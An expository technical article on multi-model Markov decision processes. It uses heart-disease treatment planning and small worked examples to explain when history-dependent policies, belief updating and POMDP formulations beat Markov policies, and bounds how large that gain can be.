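# Markov and history-dependent policies when the model is uncertain

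## Policies, histories and uncertain models

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice. In each period a decision maker sees the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Operations researchers use MDPs to plan machine maintenance, inventories and medical treatment. The standard theory assumes the probabilities are known, but in practice they are estimates, and two credible estimates may disagree. The decision maker then has a reason to consider past events as well as the current state, because they may help show which estimate is right.

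Preventive treatment for heart disease is one such case. Steimle (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, modelled patients with type 2 diabetes who see a doctor once a year from age 54 to 74. At each visit the doctor may start any of six kinds of drug, two for cholesterol and four for blood pressure. Every drug lowers the chance of a stroke or a coronary event but has side effects, so whether it is worth starting depends on the patient's risk. Two well-known sources give conflicting estimates of that risk: the equations of the Framingham Heart Study, and the risk estimator of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA). Steimle computed the best plan under each source and then evaluated it under the other. She measured results in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life marked down for the burden of treatment. For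 women, the best plan under Framingham gains about 1,670 QALYs per 1,000 patients compared with no treatment if the Framingham equations are right, but loses about 155 if the ACC/AHA estimator is right. Steimle suggests that the loss probably occurs because the plan starts many women on drugs whose side effects then outweigh a small reduction in risk.

### The model and its policies

In a finite-horizon MDP, a decision maker acts for a fixed number of periods T, called the horizon. The MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, and a final reward that depends on the state at the end. Taking action a in state s at date t earns a reward rₜ(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability pₜ(s′ | s, a). The decision maker wants to maximize the expected total reward.

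In Steimle's treatment model, the state records the patient's total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and systolic blood pressure, each in one of four bands, and the drugs the patient already takes. The 64 health states and 64 drug combinations give 4,096 states, and three end states (stroke, coronary event, death from another cause) bring the total to 4,099. The reward for a year is one minus a deduction for the side effects of the current drugs.

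A history is the sequence of all states visited and actions taken up to the present period, hₜ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ). For the patient it is the full chart, with every year's readings and every prescription. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and policies differ in how much of the chart they use:

- A **history-dependent policy** may use all of it. "Start a thiazide if blood pressure has been high at three visits running" is such a rule.
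- A **Markov policy** uses only the current state and the date: "at 60, with high blood pressure and a statin as the only drug, start a thiazide."
- A **stationary policy** is a Markov policy that also ignores the date, so the rule is the same at 60 and at 73.

These classes are nested, since a policy can ignore information available to it. Which class a policy falls into depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Under Steimle's model, a Markov policy can respond to the drugs a patient takes now, which are part of the state, but not to last year's blood pressure, which isn't. The state can also include the date. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if each period has its own copy of the states, the Markov policies of the original problem become stationary. Without those copies, stationary policies suit a finite horizon badly, because a drug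 whose benefit lies years ahead is worth more at 54 than at 73.

Any of these policies may also be randomized, meaning that it assigns probabilities to the actions and one is drawn at random. A deterministic policy always gives a single action. Grand-Clément doubts that doctors would accept a treatment rule that makes decisions partly at random, and notes that a history-dependent rule can be hard to store and deploy. A deterministic Markov policy is just a table with one action for each state and date.

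### Why the past drops out when the model is known

A reduced version of the problem has two visits and uses invented numbers. Blood pressure is either high or normal. At each visit the doctor treats or waits. Treating subtracts 1 point for side effects, and waiting subtracts nothing. After the second year the patient scores 10 points if blood pressure is normal and 0 if it is high. High pressure comes down to normal with probability 0.6 under treatment and 0.2 without it. Normal pressure stays normal with probability 0.9 under treatment and 0.85 without it.

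At the last visit, if pressure is high, treating is worth −1 + 0.6 × 10 = 5 points and waiting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the doctor should treat. If pressure is normal, treating is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and waiting is worth 8.5, so the doctor should wait. The calculation for the first visit therefore counts reaching the last visit as worth 5 with high pressure and 8.5 with normal pressure. For a patient who begins with high pressure, treating is worth −1 + 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.1 and waiting is worth 0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.7. For a patient who begins with normal pressure, treating is worth 7.15 and waiting is worth 7.975. The best plan at both visits is to treat if pressure is high and wait if it is normal.

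This procedure is backward induction. It can ignore the past because, given the current state, the past changes neither future rewards nor their probabilities. For example, four histories lead to high pressure at the second visit, since the patient's pressure began high or normal and the doctor treated or waited. After each of them, treatment works with probability 0.6, so treating is worth 5 and waiting is worth 2. In this model, treating is therefore better even for the patient whose pressure stayed high under treatment, though a doctor might hesitate to treat that patient again.

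The general proof has the same shape. Write Uₜ(hₜ) for the most that the decision maker can still expect to collect after history hₜ. Then

Uₜ(hₜ) = maxₐ { rₜ(sₜ, a) + Σⱼ pₜ(j | sₜ, a) · Uₜ₊₁(hₜ, a, j) },

where j runs over the possible next states. At the end, the final reward depends on the final state alone. Suppose that the value from date t + 1 onward also depends on the history only through the state at that date. Everything inside the braces then involves only sₜ and a, so the value at date t depends only on sₜ, and the argument repeats back to the first date. A single action attains the maximum in each state, so there is no need to randomize. Lecture notes hosted by Tel Aviv University, *Markovian Policy*, set out this induction and conclude that some deterministic Markov policy is optimal among all policies, history-dependent ones included.

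Backward induction solved the two-visit problem by computing eight numbers, without evaluating each of its 16 deterministic Markov policies or 1,024 deterministic history-dependent ones.

A companion page of the same notes, *Markovian Policy*, shows that for any history-dependent policy, optimal or not, and any starting state, some randomized Markov policy gives every state and action the same joint probability at every date. In each state at each date, the Markov policy takes each action as often as the original policy does. Suppose that all patients begin with high pressure, that the doctor treats a random half of them at the first visit, and that at the second visit the doctor treats only the previously untreated patients whose pressure is still high. Of every 100 patients, 60 have high pressure at the second visit, 20 of whom were treated at the first visit and 40 of whom were not. The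 doctor treats those 40, or two thirds of the high-pressure group. A Markov policy that treats each member of that group with probability 2/3 has the same expected total reward, because rewards depend only on the state, the action and the date.

### Doubt about the model

The doctor's hesitation over the patient who did not respond makes sense if the figure of 0.6 is in doubt. This doubt is different from the chance already in the model, which means that a woman on an excellent plan may have a stroke at 58 and a woman on a poor one may reach 74 in good health. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls this inherent variability aleatoric, or internal, uncertainty. Ignorance of the true probabilities is epistemic, or parametric, uncertainty, and only this kind shrinks with more data. Steimle uses "uncertainty" only for the first kind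 and calls the second "ambiguity".

Le Tallec (2007), in *Robust, Risk-Sensitive, and Data-driven Control of Markov Decision Processes*, observes that when a controller manages many identical, independent systems, the randomness of single runs can be expected to average out, but uncertainty about the parameters remains. For example, the number of strokes among 1,000 women will be fairly close to its expected value, but if the doctor relied on the wrong risk equations, all 1,000 will have followed the wrong plan.

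History can help in the treatment case because the true model is both unknown and fixed. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, with distinguishing static uncertainty, where one set of probabilities holds for the whole run, from dynamic uncertainty, where the probabilities may change at every step. The treatment case is static, since whichever risk equations describe a patient at 54 are meant to describe her at 64 as well. Ten years without a stroke are then slight evidence for the source that predicted fewer strokes. If the model were instead drawn independently each year, those ten years would carry no information about the eleventh. The doctor could average the two sets of probabilities and solve the result as an ordinary MDP, and a Markov policy would again be optimal.

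### The multi-model MDP and its weighted value

A multi-model MDP is a finite set of MDPs with the same states, actions and horizon. One of them is true throughout, and each model m has a weight λₘ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. The models may differ in their rewards, transition probabilities and starting distributions. Because each model specifies all of these together, the unknown quantities can depend on one another. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch (2018), in *Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs*, give the example of a queue whose service rate enters many transition probabilities and must have the same value in all of them. Rectangular uncertainty excludes such dependence because it assumes that learning the transition probabilities in one state gives no information about those in another.

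The weights are the prior probabilities of the models. They may come from expert judgment or data, or they may be equal when no source deserves more trust than another. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik (2024) describe how to obtain the models and their weights from data by updating a prior over models on logged transitions and taking a finite approximation of the result.

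Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, introduced the finite-horizon version. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch developed the same idea at the same time, calling it "concurrent MDPs". Their version has an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, and the decision maker must fix a policy before knowing the scenario. They look for the best stationary policy and show that it may have to randomize. Le Tallec had already studied finite sets of candidate models in 2007 and found most versions of the problem computationally intractable, a difficulty he called the "curse of uncertainty". Computer scientists in formal verification call the structure a multi-environment MDP, which *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) traces to Raskin and Sankur.

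Let vₘ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when model m is true. The weighted value of the policy is

W(π) = Σₘ λₘ · vₘ(π),

the sum over models of the weight times the value in that model. With equal weights on the two risk sources, Steimle's figures for women come out as follows, in QALYs gained per 1,000 patients over no treatment.

| Plan | If ACC/AHA is right | If Framingham is right | Weighted value |
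|---|---|---|---|
| Best under ACC/AHA | 205.2 | 1,401.1 | 803.1 |
| Best under Framingham | −155.3 | 1,670.4 | 757.5 |
| Compromise plan | 147.9 | 1,464.1 | 806.0 |

Steimle computed the compromise plan, a deterministic Markov policy, with a fast approximate method that takes both sources into account. It is not the best plan under either source, but it has the highest weighted value of the three, exceeding the ACC/AHA plan's by less than 3 QALYs per 1,000 women.

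Under a worst-case objective, the decision maker chooses the policy with the highest value in its least favourable model. Under a regret objective, the decision maker minimizes the policy's largest shortfall, across the models, from the best policy for each model. Su and Petrik point out that minimizing the average shortfall instead is the same as solving the weighted-value problem, because the best policy's value in each model does not depend on the policy chosen.

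### Markov, history and known-model values

How much history is worth depends on three numbers. The Markov value is the best weighted value that any Markov policy attains. The history value is the best that any history-dependent policy attains. The known-model value is what a decision maker could expect who learned the true model at the start, before the first action. They always stand in this order:

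Markov value ≤ history value ≤ known-model value.

The first inequality holds because every Markov policy is also a history-dependent policy, so the best history-dependent policy does at least as well as the best Markov policy. The second holds because any history-dependent policy earns at most what the best policy for each model earns in that model, and averaging over the models with the same weights preserves the inequality. The upper limit is easy to compute. Once the model is known, a Markov policy is optimal, so backward induction can solve each model separately as an ordinary MDP, and the results can then be averaged.

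For the women in Steimle's study, the known-model value is the average of 205.2 and 1,670.4, or 937.8. No single plan can achieve this value, because it assumes the doctor follows one plan if ACC/AHA is right and another if Framingham is, but it is still an upper bound on the history value. The compromise plan is a Markov policy with a value of 806.0, so the Markov value is at least that, and the gain from history (the history value minus the Markov value) is at most 131.8 QALYs per 1,000 women, or about 48 quality-adjusted days each. For men, the same calculation gives a gain of at most 28 QALYs per 1,000, or about ten days each. These limits are generous because they assume the doctor knows the right source at the first visit, whereas a doctor who has to learn it from the patient's chart would find out late.

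In a known model the Markov and history values are equal, but the copying argument can fail when there is more than one possible model, because the matching Markov policy depends on the model. In the two-visit example, the Markov policy treated high pressure with probability 2/3 because treatment worked with probability 0.6. If treatment worked with probability 0.3, then 35 treated and 40 untreated patients out of every 100 would arrive at the second visit with high pressure, and the matching probability would be 8/15. A doctor who does not know which figure is true can still follow the history-dependent rule, which depends only on the patient's chart, but no single Markov policy copies that rule in both models.

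## Why the current state is no longer enough

When no Markov policy matches the best history-dependent policy, using a Markov policy can lose much of the attainable reward, with a loss of up to half in a small example from Steimle's thesis.

### An early clue and a late decision

Steimle's example has six states, two models and three decision dates. The system starts in state 1. States 1, 2 and 3 offer only one action each, so the decision maker has no choice to make until state 4, which offers two actions. In each model, every transition is deterministic.

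| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | After action 1 | After action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | State 1 | State 2 | State 4 | State 5 (1 point) | State 6 (0 points) |
| Model 2 | State 1 | State 3 | State 4 | State 6 (0 points) | State 5 (1 point) |

A history-dependent policy can take action 1 if the system passed through state 2, and action 2 if it passed through state 3. This earns 1 point in either model, so the history value is 1 for any choice of weights. Even a decision maker who knew the model from the start could not earn more.

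A Markov policy must use the same action probabilities in state 4 regardless of how it got there. If it takes action 1 there with probability q, it earns q in model 1 and 1 − q in model 2, so its weighted value is qλ₁ + (1 − q)λ₂. This is linear in q, so it is maximized at q = 0 or q = 1, and the Markov value is the larger of the two weights. That value is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.9 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because the policy can always take the action that earns 1 in the more likely model.

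The proof that history can be ignored in a known model relied on a single set of transition probabilities that depended only on the current state and action. In state 4 the decision maker no longer has such a set. Action 1 leads to the rewarding state with probability 1 after a visit to state 2, but with probability 0 after a visit to state 3. Anyone following a Markov policy sees which of these two states occurs at date 2, when there is nothing to decide, but has to ignore this information at date 3.

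### Updating the belief

In most problems the evidence is less decisive, and the decision maker combines it into a belief βₜ, where βₜ(m) is the probability of model m given the history hₜ. Before the first observation, this probability equals the weight λₘ. After seeing the starting state, the decision maker multiplies each weight by the probability that its model gives to that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

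Now suppose that the decision maker takes action a in state s and the next state turns out to be j. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(m | hₜ, a, j) = P(j | m, hₜ, a) · P(m | hₜ, a) / P(j | hₜ, a).

Two facts simplify the right-hand side. Within model m, the next state depends only on s and a, so the first factor is that model's transition probability, pₘ(j | s, a). The decision maker also chose a knowing nothing beyond hₜ, so the choice is no evidence about the model, and the second factor is just βₜ(m). The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all the models. Hence

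βₜ₊₁(m) = pₘ(j | s, a) · βₜ(m) / Σₖ pₖ(j | s, a) · βₜ(k).

In words, multiply each model's old probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale.

The two-visit blood pressure problem shows how this affects a decision. As before, treating costs 1 point, and a patient who ends with normal pressure scores 10. Without treatment, high pressure comes down with probability 0.2. The effect of treatment on high pressure is now uncertain. In model 1, which has weight 1/3, treatment brings the pressure down with probability 0.6. In model 2, which has weight 2/3, the probability is 0.2, the same as without treatment. The true model may differ from patient to patient, so each chart is evidence only about that patient.

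A new doctor takes over just before the last visit and reads two patients' charts. Both patients had high pressure at the first visit and have it now. The previous doctor treated the first patient but not the second.

For the first patient, the probability of staying high was 0.4 in model 1 and 0.8 in model 2. The probability of model 1 therefore falls from 1/3 to

(1/3 × 0.4) / (1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.8) = 0.2.

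A second treatment would work with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28. Treating is worth −1 + 2.8 = 1.8 points and waiting is worth 2, so the doctor should wait. For the untreated patient, the probability of staying high was 0.8 in both models, so the belief stays at 1/3. Treatment would work with probability 1/3 and is worth about 2.33 points, so the doctor should treat. The two patients are in the same state at the same date but need different actions.

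The new doctor did not have to know what rule the previous one followed, because the belief update does not depend on the policy that produced the history. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) count this among the useful properties of a belief in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. But if the previous doctor had acted on something missing from the chart, such as a relative's good response to the same drug, the decision to treat would itself be evidence about the model, and the formula would leave that evidence out.

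### The true model as a hidden state

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. A multi-model MDP becomes a POMDP if the state includes the identity of the true model, a connection that Steimle credits to Le Tallec. The full state is then a pair (s, m), and the decision maker sees s but never m. Action a moves (s, m) to (j, m) with probability pₘ(j | s, a), so m never changes. The reward is model m's ordinary reward, rₘ(s, a). The probability of starting in (s, m) is λₘ times the probability of starting in s under model m.

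Any policy that chooses actions based on past states and actions has the same value in both formulations. In the POMDP, a run uses model m with probability λₘ, and policy π has expected reward vₘ(π) in that model. Its overall expected reward is therefore Σₘ λₘ · vₘ(π), which is its weighted value.

The weights must enter only once, through either the rewards or the prior. Steimle's proof of the equivalence multiplies the rewards by the weights, while her later belief formulas put the weights into the prior. Either works, provided the prior is uniform in the first case and the rewards are unweighted in the second. Doing both would square the weights, so a decision maker who gave two models weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would in effect be using 9/10 and 1/10 after normalization. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, build the same kind of pairs but leave the rewards unweighted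 and represent all uncertainty about the model in the starting belief.

In a general POMDP, the belief assigns a probability to every hidden state. Here the decision maker sees s, so only the pairs containing s can have positive probability. Steimle's treatment model has 4,099 states and two sources of risk estimates, which makes 8,198 pairs, but only two of them are possible at any one visit. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the doctor needs only one of them in addition to the patient's visible state.

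It remains to show that the doctor needs nothing else from the chart. Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which a summary of the history, updated from period to period, is good enough for optimal decisions. It must determine the expected reward of each action, and it must determine the probabilities of its own next value. The current state and the belief together meet both conditions. The expected reward of action a is Σₘ β(m) · rₘ(s, a). The next state is j with probability Σₘ β(m) · pₘ(j | s, a), and once j is known the update formula gives the next belief. Backward induction therefore works as it did in a known model, with the pair (s, β) in place of s:

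Vₜ(s, β) = maxₐ { Σₘ β(m) · rₘ(s, a) + Σⱼ [Σₘ β(m) · pₘ(j | s, a)] · Vₜ₊₁(j, β′) },

where β′ is the belief after taking action a and seeing j. At the end, the value is the final reward averaged over the models by the belief.

As in a known model, a single action attains each maximum, so an optimal policy can work out the belief from the history and act on it without randomizing. Steimle states as a corollary that some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal. Sinha and Mahajan reach the same conclusion using Kuhn's theorem from game theory. A decision maker who remembers everything can do all the randomizing at the start, by drawing one deterministic policy and following it. The expected reward of the randomized policy is then an average over deterministic policies, at least one of which does no worse than the average.

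### What it means to call the problem Markovian

The optimal policy is a Markov policy in an enlarged state. Powell, in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, would object to the word "enlarged", because he claims that "All properly modeled systems are Markovian." He defines a state variable as a function of the history that is necessary and sufficient, together with newly arriving information, for computing the rewards, the constraints and the transitions. By this definition, a description that lacks something needed for these computations is not yet a state.

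Powell gives the example of a battery owner who trades electricity with the grid at a price that depends on the last three prices. Powell treats all three prices as the state from the outset, whereas a common description calls only the latest price the state, notes that the process depends on its history, and adds the two earlier prices to make it Markovian. If the owner does not know the coefficients of the price equation, the running estimates of those coefficients also belong in the state. By the same reasoning, the state of a multi-model MDP is (s, β), of which the decision maker can see only s.

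One author may write that the best policy depends on history and another that it is Markovian, and both can be right about the same problem if they define the state differently. Powell's definition is useful in modelling because the usual recursion applies once the state includes the belief.

Maintaining the belief still takes work. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) note in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* that every stochastic process is Markov if its state is its complete past. Such a state compresses nothing, and the recursion runs over the tree of all possible histories. A problem's difficulty therefore depends more on how small a Markovian state can be, and how much work it takes to maintain, than on whether one exists.

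The belief is usually much smaller than the history, but someone still has to compute it every period from the probabilities of all the candidate models and store it until the next. The policy also has to specify an action for every belief that can arise. A clinic that uses a printed table of treatments would need another entry for the probability that Framingham is correct, and its staff would have to calculate that probability from each patient's chart.

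The difficulty of updating the belief depends on what is hidden. Powell warns that in a general POMDP each entry of the new belief requires sums over all the hidden states, repeated for every action and observation, and he considers the calculation hopeless with 10,000 states. A multi-model MDP avoids most of this work. With two models, the update takes two multiplications, an addition and a division. Planning for all the beliefs that might arise is harder, and Steimle proves that it remains hard in general even with this structure. With an unlimited range of candidate models, the update may also be infeasible. *MATE* (2026), which studies problems where an unobserved context determines the transition probabilities, says that computing the belief exactly is typically intractable and that the belief may have no finite description.

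Powell also claims that all models of real problems are possibly non-Markovian. He imagines health officials who forecast influenza from past case counts, while the true spread also depends on the temperature over several earlier periods. Their model is Markovian only because they assume it is. Likewise, the belief is a sufficient summary only if one of the candidate models is true. If a patient's real risk follows neither Framingham nor ACC/AHA, her chart may hold useful evidence that a probability split between the two does not capture.

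### When the current state carries the evidence

A Markov policy can still respond to some evidence, because the current state may itself be evidence. In the six-state example, a decision maker in state 2 knows that model 1 is true, so a Markov policy could have chosen correctly there if state 2 had offered a real choice. But a Markov policy cannot use evidence from earlier states that the current state does not preserve.

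A three-period example shows how this works when the evidence is noisy. Two models are equally likely, and each period allows one of two actions, A or B. In model 1, A succeeds with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In model 2, these probabilities are reversed. Each success earns 1 point. The state records only whether the last attempt succeeded or failed, and is blank at the start.

A decision maker who can use the full history succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.5, whichever action they pick. If they pick A, a success raises the probability of model 1 to 0.7 and a failure lowers it to 0.3. Choosing the action that suits the more likely model then succeeds on the next attempt with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

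Two results are available before the third attempt. A success with A and a failure with B are equally strong evidence for model 1. With probability 0.58, both results favor the same model, which then has probability 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845, and the matching action succeeds with probability 0.638. With probability 0.42, the results conflict, the belief returns to 0.5, and either action succeeds half the time. The third attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.58 × 0.638 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.58, and the history value is 0.5 + 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.66.

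Sixteen histories can precede the third attempt, but they lead to only three beliefs. The decision maker doesn't need the second result either. Trying A once, then choosing A for every later attempt if it succeeded or B if it failed, also earns 1.66.

A Markov policy cannot follow even that simple rule, because the state no longer includes the first result by the third attempt. Steimle proves that some deterministic Markov policy attains the Markov value, so we have 32 candidates to compare. By symmetry, the first action can again be A. The table gives the chance of success at each attempt, with the best choice at the third.

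| Policy | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.66 |
| Markov, same second action after success or failure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Markov, A after success and B after failure | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| Markov, B after success and A after failure | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.42 |

If the second action is the same whatever happened first, the policy doesn't use the first result, but the second result then gives evidence about the model. For example, if the second action is always A, a success is evidence for model 1, and the third action can respond to it.

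If the second action responds to the first result, the second attempt is more likely to succeed, but its result alone no longer helps identify the model. A recorded success may have come from A, which would point to model 1, or from B, which would point to model 2, and the state doesn't include which action was taken. The second attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 in model 1 and 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 in model 2. Since a success is equally likely under both models, a policy using only the current state has to guess on the third attempt.

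The Markov value is therefore 1.58, and the gain from history is 0.08. If the state recorded the last action along with its result, a Markov policy could close this gap without calculating beliefs. The policy "try A, keep it after a success and switch after a failure, then repeat the last action" would be Markov in that state, and it earns 1.66.

### Evidence that arrives and evidence that must be sought

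In the six-state example, the decision maker receives the clue whatever they do. Similarly, the results of A and B are equally informative, so a decision maker with the full history never has to give up a likely success in order to learn. Evidence about the two sources of heart risk also builds up year by year, whichever drugs the patient takes.

Other evidence appears only if the decision maker acts to obtain it. Under the update formula, an action can change the belief only if the models make different predictions about its outcome. In the blood pressure example, the models made the same predictions about waiting, so the untreated patient's chart contained no evidence about the drug, and a doctor would have to prescribe it to learn whether it works.

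Powell distinguishes passive from active learning. Learning is passive if the battery owner's trades don't affect the price of electricity, because the owner can learn the price equation just by watching. It is active if large purchases push the price up. The owner then learns more about the equation from varied trades than from cautious ones, and a trade that looks wrong on current estimates may be worth making for the information it provides.

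For example, a doctor chooses between two drugs in each of two years and earns 1 point for each year in which the chosen drug works. The old drug works in any given year with probability 0.5 in both models. The new one works with probability 0.8 in model 1 and 0.1 in model 2, and the models are equally likely. For a single year the old drug is better, by 0.5 to 0.45. Using it for both years earns an expected 1 point, and the doctor learns nothing about which model is correct. If the doctor starts with the new drug, it works in the first year with probability 0.45. The probability of model 1 then rises to 0.889, and the new drug's chance of working in the second year is 0.722. If it fails, the doctor goes back to the old drug. The expected score for the second year is 0.45 × 0.722 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the total is 1.05. Compared with using the old drug throughout, starting with the new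 one loses an expected 0.05 points in the first year and gains 0.1 in the second.

Backward induction over states and beliefs finds such trials without a separate bonus for learning, because of the shape of the value function. If the doctor commits to one drug for the second year, the expected reward is linear in β, the probability of model 1. It is 0.5 for the old drug and 0.1 + 0.7β for the new one. A doctor who is free to choose gets the higher of the two, so the value function consists of two straight pieces and bends upward where they meet, at β = 4/7. Steimle proves that the value function of a multi-model MDP is always piecewise linear and convex. An informative result moves the belief up or down, but the average belief over all possible results equals the current one. Because the value function is convex, the average value at the new beliefs is at least the value at the current belief.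 Evidence therefore never lowers the expected value of later decisions for someone free to use it. It adds no value if all the beliefs it could lead to lie on the same straight piece, since the doctor would choose the same drug anyway.

If the state records whether the last drug worked, a Markov policy is enough for the two-year trial. It can prescribe the new drug in the first year, then keep it after a success or drop it after a failure. Because the first prescription is fixed, the first-year result always refers to the new drug. With a third year, the best history-dependent policy earns 1.65 points and the best Markov policy about 1.57, because a second-year success may have come from either drug and the state does not record which.

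## How large the gain can be and when it pays

Using history added 0.08 successes to a total of 1.58 in the three-attempt example and could double the reward in the six-state example. Limits on the gain follow from the definitions of the three values.

### Upper bounds on the gain

The gain from history is at most the known-model value minus the value of the best Markov policy. Steimle calls this difference the expected value of perfect information, a term from stochastic programming. Replacing the best Markov policy with any other gives a looser limit, as with the compromise plan in the treatment problem.

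A second bound limits the ratio of the two values. Suppose that there are M models and that all rewards are zero or positive. Let Vₘ be the best value attainable in model m, and let πₘ be a Markov policy that attains it. A decision maker who follows πₘ whatever the true model is earns Vₘ if m is true and at least 0 otherwise, so the weighted value of πₘ is at least λₘVₘ. The Markov value is therefore at least the largest of the M products λ₁V₁, …, λ_M V_M. The known-model value is the sum of the same products, and a sum of M numbers is at most M times the largest. Hence

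history value ≤ known-model value ≤ M × Markov value.

With two models, a history-dependent policy can earn at most twice as much as the best Markov policy. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, state the same limit for equally likely models with rewards of 0 or 1. The derivation must allow Markov policies to depend on the date, because the best policy for a single model may do so.

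No smaller multiple would be correct for every problem, as extending the six-state example to M equally likely models shows. The system passes through one of M different states at date 2, depending on the model, and then reaches a common state with M actions. Action m earns 1 point in model m and nothing in the others. A history-dependent policy can always earn 1 point, whereas any Markov policy earns 1/M on average.

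The ratio reaches M only when the models contribute equally to the known-model value. If one model's product λₘVₘ makes up a share p of the known-model value, the Markov value is at least p times the known-model value. When p is 90%, a history-dependent policy can therefore improve on the Markov value by at most about 11%, even if there are 50 other models.

The ratio bound fails when rewards can be negative. Subtracting 1 point from every final reward in the six-state example, with equal weights, lowers the history value to 0 and the Markov value to −0.5. The history value is then more than twice the Markov value, which violates the bound, although the gain is still 0.5. The bound can also be uninformative when rewards are positive. The treatment model counts every year of life, so a factor of two would allow history to double a patient's quality-adjusted years, whereas the earlier limit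 on the gain is about 48 days for each woman.

Researchers in stochastic optimization study a similar ratio, the adaptivity gap. It is the worst-case ratio, over all problems of a given type, between the best policy that responds to what it observes and the best plan that fixes every choice in advance. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) proves that the gap is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, for a class of problems in which items make random contributions with diminishing returns. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) shows that the gap grows with the number of items for some covering problems, where the aim is to minimize cost. Neither result carries over to Markov policies, which, unlike fixed plans, can respond to the current state. The corresponding worst-case ratio between history-dependent and Markov policies is the M derived above.

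### A loss that grows with time

A bound on the ratio still lets the gain grow as rewards accumulate. Su and Petrik prove that in some multi-model MDPs the loss from using a Markov policy grows in proportion to time, whichever Markov policy the decision maker picks. In symbols, there is a constant c > 0 such that every Markov policy π has

Rₜ(π) ≥ c · t for all sufficiently large t,

where Rₜ(π) is the loss over t periods. The printed theorem has the inequality the other way round and denies that any Markov policy keeps its loss below a multiple of t. That cannot be right, because with bounded rewards no policy's loss can grow faster than t. The proof establishes the version given here.

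Su and Petrik's example has four states and two models. The system starts in state 1, where the decision maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action leads to state 2 and earns 2 points in both models. The risky action leads to state 3 and earns nothing in model 1, but leads to state 4 and earns 3 points in model 2. From states 2, 3 and 4, the system returns to state 1 in the next period whatever the decision maker does, so the decision maker's choice matters only every second period.

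Suppose that the models are equally likely and that the system visits state 1 n times. The risky action gives 1.5 points on average. It also reveals the model, because states 3 and 4 are different, but a Markov policy can't use that information once the system is back in state 1 for the next choice. Each choice can therefore be evaluated separately. The safe action gives 2 points, so the best Markov policy always takes it, for a total of 2n.

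A history-dependent policy can take the risky action at the first visit and adapt to the result. If the system went to state 3, the policy takes the safe action from then on and earns 2 points a visit. If it went to state 4, the policy stays with the risky action and earns 3. The later visits are worth 2.5 points on average, so the expected total is

1.5 + 2.5(n − 1) = 2.5n − 1.

Postponing the risky action by one visit loses half a point, because one visit earns 2 points instead of 2.5. The decision maker should therefore take the risky action immediately or not at all.

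| Visits to state 1 | Best Markov policy | Explore, then adapt | Model known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| n | 2n | 2.5n − 1 | 2.5n |

The two policies have equal value at n = 2. For larger n, the history-dependent policy's value exceeds the Markov policy's by n/2 − 1, which grows without limit, but the ratio of the two values approaches only 1.25.

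Su and Petrik define the loss relative to the best history-dependent policy, but the constant in their proof is min{2λ, 1 − λ}/2 per period, where λ is the weight of model 1. With equal weights this is 0.25 per period, or 0.5 per visit, which is the Markov policy's loss relative to someone who knows the model. Its loss relative to the best history-dependent policy is t/4 − 1 over t = 2n periods. This is zero at t = 4, so the proof's constant is too large for the loss as they define it. The theorem still holds with a smaller constant, since t/4 − 1 is at least t/8 for t ≥ 8.

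The history-dependent policy falls short of the known-model value by 1 point, however long the run. Su and Petrik contrast Markov policies in this respect with Thompson sampling, a history-dependent method that draws a model at random according to the current belief, acts as if that model were true, and then updates the belief. They add that such sampling-based methods have guarantees over long horizons but none over short ones.

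In their example, Thompson sampling takes the safe action, which provides no information about the model, with probability 1/2 at each visit before the first risky action. It scores 0.25 points less than the best Markov policy over one visit and 0.125 less over two, but about 0.19 more over three. As the number of visits grows, its shortfall from the value achievable with a known model approaches 1.5 points, half a point more than for exploring immediately.

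### The break-even point when history has a cost

Now suppose that keeping the history and acting on it costs a fixed amount c over the whole run, in the same units as the rewards. In the example with equal weights, history pays if n/2 − 1 exceeds c, which means

n > 2 + 2c.

At a cost of 3 points, the decision maker needs more than 8 visits. The same reasoning applies whenever one trial reveals the model. If the trial gives up x points of expected reward and the knowledge is worth g points at each later visit, history pays when

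n > 1 + (x + c)/g.

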